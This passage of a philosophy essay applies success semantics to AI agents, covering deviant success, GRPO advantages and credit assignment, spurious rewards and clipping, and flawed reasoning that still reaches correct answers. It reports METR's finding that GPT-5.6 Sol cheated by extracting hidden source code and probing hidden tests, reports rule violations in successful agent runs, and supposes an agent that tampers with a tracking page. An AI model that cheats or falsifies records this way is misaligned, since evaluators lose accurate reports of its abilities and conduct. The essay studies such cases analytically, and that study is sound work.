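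A few successes, however, were accidents. The simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never carried the action out. If the action would have been a mistake, the database stayed correct and the run passed. Like some of the helpers in the park, the customer corrected the result without correcting the agent, but did so unintentionally.

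The share of successes that break a rule depends heavily on the rules and on how the test defines success. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found violations in 48 of 58 perfect-scoring runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on τ²-bench, a later version of the test, but many of these were formal, such as writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) found far fewer on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, because a forbidden change to the database often makes the task fail as well. In one set of runs, 1 of 152 successes broke a rule, and in another, 10 of 189 did. On AgentDojo, a test in which the tools' output may be untrustworthy, 71 of 570 successes contained a violation.

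### The agent's plan and the evaluator's intention

The question of which successes to count became pressing in June 2026, when METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains this horizon as the time people would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time.

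GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which for METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another case it put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same way, though it thinks that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat. Its estimate depends almost entirely on how one scores these attempts:

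| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left it with no data for several of the informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range where it trusts its tasks.

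METR doesn't discuss theories of action, but cheating doesn't by itself make a success deviant in Davidson's sense, which concerns the relation between an agent's own reasons and what happens. When the stampeding boars killed the gunman's victim, the victim died in a way the gunman hadn't planned. An agent that sets out to find the hidden source code, finds it, reads the expected answer and submits it may have followed its plan at every step. If the agent can act intentionally at all, it passed the test intentionally. It departed only from the *evaluator's* intention that it should pass by solving the problem.

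A success can also depart from both the agent's plan and the evaluator's intention. Suppose the agent tries to read the hidden tests, and the attempt crashes the scoring program, which then records a pass. Other successes depart only from the agent's plan. For example, an agent might change a line of code for a mistaken reason and happen to repair the program. The evaluator gets the working program she wanted, but the agent produced it by luck.

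When an agent cheats and its plan works, the success can be excellent evidence about the content of its states. The agent could hardly have extracted the answer without some state that was right about where the answer was. But the success is poor evidence that the agent represented the problem the evaluator had set, since it might have submitted the same answer without understanding the problem.

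To count such a run, a success semanticist has to ask whether it fulfilled the *agent's* goal, which METR's choice between scoring rules doesn't settle. The run succeeded if the goal was to pass the test, but if the goal was to write a working program, copying an expected output may have left it unfulfilled, however high the score. The score alone can't show which goal the agent had, and neither can repetition, since an agent might cheat successfully in eight runs out of eight.

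The evaluator would learn more by changing the relevant fact. If she put a wrong answer in the hidden source code, an agent that copies would submit it, while one that solves the problem would still submit the right answer. The same test would expose an agent that was supposed to get parcels to an office but had learnt to change the courier's tracking page to "delivered", because it would carry on as before even if the office closed for good.

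## One success in eight training attempts

Testing an agent repeatedly doesn't change it, but training changes it according to how its attempts turn out. A lucky success in training might therefore both provide evidence of what a state is about and help give later states their content, since those states exist partly because of it. Millikan's theory allows for this, because it derives a state's content from the past successes that explain why the state exists. Whyte's use of reinforcement to explain basic desires also allows for it. Whether a lucky success can help give states their content depends on what the training method does with it.

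### Comparing attempts in a group

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and an update adjusts the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine what the network does. A widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a common foundation for training agents that browse the web, look for information and use tools. In its simplest form it works like this:

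1. The model makes several attempts at the same task.
2. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.
3. Subtracting the group's mean reward from an attempt's reward, and dividing by the group's standard deviation, gives the attempt's *advantage*.
4. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size.

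Suppose an agent tries eight times to get a parcel to an office and one parcel arrives. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.33. The success has an advantage of +2.65 and each failure one of −0.38. The figures change with the number of successes:

| Successes in eight attempts | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
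| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A success therefore counts most when it is rare. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an attempt's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others at the same prompt. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, none did better than the others, and *My FAULT* (2026) notes that such groups contribute no update based on the outcome.

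This can make a fluke very influential early in training. For example, an update might use sixteen groups of eight attempts by an agent that is still very bad at deliveries. Every attempt fails in fifteen of the groups. In the sixteenth, one attempt succeeds because a neighbour finds the parcel in the street and carries it to the office. The whole update then comes from that group.

### Credit for every step

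An agent's attempt can take dozens of steps, and the reward arrives only at the end. In the basic method, every token (a word or part of a word) the model wrote during an attempt gets the same advantage (*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, 2025). If the agent looked up the opening hours, consulted a map of the wrong city, and then booked a courier, all three steps get an advantage of +2.65.

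*TRIAGE* (2026) describes how GRPO therefore reinforces redundant or harmful steps in successful attempts and penalises useful exploration in failed ones. According to *ECHO* (2026), only a small subset of the steps in a long task may support the final answer, which makes uniform credit noisy.

*TRIAGE* proposes adjusting each step's credit according to the role it played. On simulated household tasks, questions that require searching, and a simulated shop, this gave two models higher success rates than GRPO did. Most of the gain came from detecting steps that had set the agent back during successful attempts. But a success semanticist can't simply rely on such corrections, because deciding what role a step played usually requires knowing what the step was about.

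### When luck cancels out

Even uniform credit has some protection against luck. Suppose the agent begins its messages to couriers with "Good morning" in four of a group of eight attempts. The greeting makes no difference to whether parcels arrive, and one of the eight attempts succeeds. If the successful attempt contains the greeting, the advantages of the four attempts with it add up to about +1.5. If it doesn't, they add up to about −1.5. The two cases are equally likely, so over many groups the expected effect on the greeting is zero.

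Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Spurious Rewards* for rewards that are independent of what the model did. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so with such a reward each attempt's expected advantage is zero. The expected update is then zero too, at least if the method does nothing further to the advantages.

A particular training run can drift even when the expected effect is zero. The greeting may happen to appear in several early successes and become a habit, and later updates may not undo it. On Millikan's theory, though, the habit wouldn't have the function of delivering parcels, any more than a bird's display has the function of saving chicks if just as many survive without it.

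### Gains from random rewards

Shao and colleagues also trained models with rewards that ranged from accurate to useless. The table shows how much 300 training steps raised the score of one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on a set of 500 mathematics problems. The model solved 49.4 per cent of the problems before those steps.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
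| The model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| The same, using only questions where that answer was wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. But the useless rewards generally did little for models from the Llama and OLMo families, or made them worse. Even with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards did clearly better on a 2025 competition whose questions were newer than the model. There the other rewards changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

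Shao and colleagues trace much of the gain to a habit the model already had. In 65 per cent of its answers, it wrote a Python program, which it could not run, and then predicted the output. These answers were correct 60.9 per cent of the time, much more often than its answers without code. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code eventually rose to 95.6 per cent. They also made the untrained model start every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", and its score rose from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent. The same opening lowered the score of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6 to 22.2 per cent, because that model did worse when it used code.

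Shao and colleagues point to *clipping*, a part of GRPO that limits how fast the model changes, to explain why coin tosses encourage a habit when the expected update would otherwise be zero. GRPO makes several updates from one batch of attempts. If a token has already become more than 20 per cent likelier than it was when the model made the attempts, clipping cancels any further push upwards but still allows pushes downwards. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches this limit at 0.024. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, so it never applies. Likely tokens can therefore keep rising while unlikely ones are held back, and the model does more of what it already tended to do.

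In support of this, random rewards brought no robust improvement when Shao and colleagues switched clipping off. Some runs without clipping still improved a lot and others got worse, apparently by chance. Such drift could turn a greeting into a habit. In 2025 they presented the role of clipping as a conjecture, but in their revised abstract of February 2026 they say they have shown that clipping can amplify such habits. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise finds that clipped updates under random rewards mostly change how widely the model spreads probability over possible outputs.

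*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the research, describes two competing explanations for the gains from random rewards. One is that the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60 per cent of a problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 per cent of the 500 problems, against 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. The other is that stronger models of any family gain from random rewards, and that clipping is too weak to provide a signal. The review considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem accompanied the string. So the prompt can evoke useful behaviour, which some random updates then strengthen.

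On any of these explanations, the coin tosses did not select code for producing correct answers, since they rewarded wrong answers just as often. If the habit of writing code has the function of solving problems, it must have acquired that function earlier, when the model learnt to predict text. So an agent can improve during training without acquiring states that training selected for their success. To test whether training had selected a certain state for delivering parcels, engineers could train a second copy of the agent with random rewards. If the state became just as common in that copy, deliveries would not explain why it had spread.

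### Correct answers from flawed reasoning

Even when rewards depend on the answer, a model can earn them with bad reasoning, just as the traveller with the fast watch caught her train. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) investigated whether rewarding only the answer improves the reasoning behind it.

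Their argument uses averages. Let *p* be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, α the chance that correct reasoning leads to a correct answer, β the chance that flawed reasoning does, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the average advantages are:

- for attempts with correct reasoning, (1 − *p*)(α − β)/σ
- for attempts with flawed reasoning, −*p*(α − β)/σ

If α is greater than β, training makes correct reasoning more likely. An attempt that reaches the right answer through a mistake still gets full credit, but attempts with such mistakes fail more often than attempts with correct reasoning, and those failures outweigh the lucky success.

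To test this, Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained this way. Another language model judged the reasoning behind each answer several times. When only the answers counted and the models got up to 1,024 attempts per problem, the original model caught up with the trained one and sometimes did better. When the reasoning also had to be right, the trained model stayed ahead on two difficult competitions, from 2024 and 2025, however many attempts were allowed. The difference was less clear on two easier sets, and training brought no improvement on a set with many physics problems.

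They also ran the training themselves to follow it over time. The share of correct answers that had correct reasoning began to rise in the earliest steps, but it rose slowly. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. This is unsurprising under GRPO, because when every attempt at a question ends in the correct answer, the group contributes no update, so training doesn't correct a mistake that always leads to the correct answer. Similarly, the traveller who took both the time and the timetable from a misset phone never missed a train, so she had no missed train to alert her to the error.

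All of this evidence comes from mathematics and a few models. The judge was a fairly small language model, though Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand. The result also depends on α being greater than β. Wen and colleagues accept that a bias left over from earlier training may happen to produce correct answers, and that GRPO could then reinforce it.

### Luck that training preserves

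The two formulas are not specific to reasoning. Wen and colleagues replace "correct" and "flawed" with "long" and "short" to explain why models write longer answers as training goes on. One can also put deviant success into the formulas, but that goes beyond what they claim.

Suppose the agent writes the wrong street number on 20 per cent of its parcels. The person who lives at the wrong address is helpful, so 30 per cent of those parcels still reach the office. The courier usually fails to find the office's entrance, so only 10 per cent of the correctly addressed parcels arrive. In a large group, the average advantage is +0.46 for writing the wrong number and −0.12 for writing the right one, so training will make the agent write the wrong number more often.

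So training tends to cancel luck that is independent of what the agent does, but it preserves a deviant route that works repeatedly. The greeting had no systematic effect on deliveries, but the wrong number has one because of the neighbour. A state that spreads in this way exists because it led to success. A theory based on selection would therefore have to count the neighbour's help among the normal conditions for the state's success, and might even allow the state to represent that a helpful neighbour is there. Ramsey's principle required a similar conclusion about the bedridden patient and his nurse.

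### Success at what?

Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, include a history of selection in their conditions for *grounding*, which concerns how a symbol such as "cat" can be about cats for the system that uses it. Besides requiring that a system's meanings match the intended ones, they require that some mechanism inside the system meets two conditions:

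- The system acquired the mechanism through training or evolution because it improved success at the kind of task in question.
- Switching the mechanism off would lower the rate of success by at least a stated margin.

The habit of saying "Good morning" fails both conditions, because it makes no difference to how many parcels arrive. The mechanism that writes the wrong street number meets both, because training preserved it for its success and fewer parcels would arrive without it. Quigley and Maynard could still object that the line on the parcel was meant to give the office's address and doesn't. That criticism is legitimate in their work, because they offer an evaluation and leave the metaphysics of meaning aside. But a theory that explains content by success can't assume an intended meaning.

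They conclude that language models lack the required history for tasks in the world unless their training includes interaction with the world or feedback grounded in it. Learning to predict text selects mechanisms because they work on text. Further training on people's judgements of the model's answers connects the model to the world only indirectly. Their conclusion allows that reinforcement learning on real deliveries could supply the missing history.

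What training selects for depends on what earns the reward. If the reward depends on the courier's tracking page, training also favours tampering with the page. If it depends on the recipient confirming that she has the parcel, the agent will find it much harder to succeed without delivering it. Many training environments, such as the simulated household and shop in *TRIAGE*, contain no parcels, so training there selects for getting a program's records into the right state.

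A pilot who has only flown a simulator still has beliefs about aeroplanes, but she knew about aeroplanes before she first used the simulator. An AI agent's states may similarly have content about offices and parcels from its earlier training on text. If so, success in the simulator didn't give them that content.

### Success after training

A released model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. If an agent delivers a parcel on Monday, whether through skill or a neighbour's help, the network that runs on Tuesday is the same as if the parcel had been lost. On a theory that requires selection, such a success doesn't contribute to the content of the network's states.

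A success may still affect what the agent does next through the text it works from. For example, the agent might note that a certain courier was reliable and read the note on Tuesday. *TR-ICRL* (2026) studied a related effect by giving Qwen2.5-7B messages about its rewards as it worked on questions, without retraining it. The model did better with messages based on the most common answer than with spurious ones, but even spurious messages were better than none. The paper's explanation is that on hard questions, being told it was wrong made the model reconsider an answer that really was wrong. An effect like this lasts only as long as the messages remain in the text.

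Developers can also collect records of successful deliveries and train on them later. Monday's success would then contribute to selection, but only in the network produced by the new training. Likewise, the one success in eight can help give content only to the states of the updated network.

Ramsey's principle doesn't have this restriction. If one network learnt from real deliveries and another reached the same weights through a long run of coin tosses, Ramsey's principle would give their states the same content. On a theory that requires selection for delivering parcels, the second network would be like Millikan's accidental double, and only the first could have acquired content from its training.
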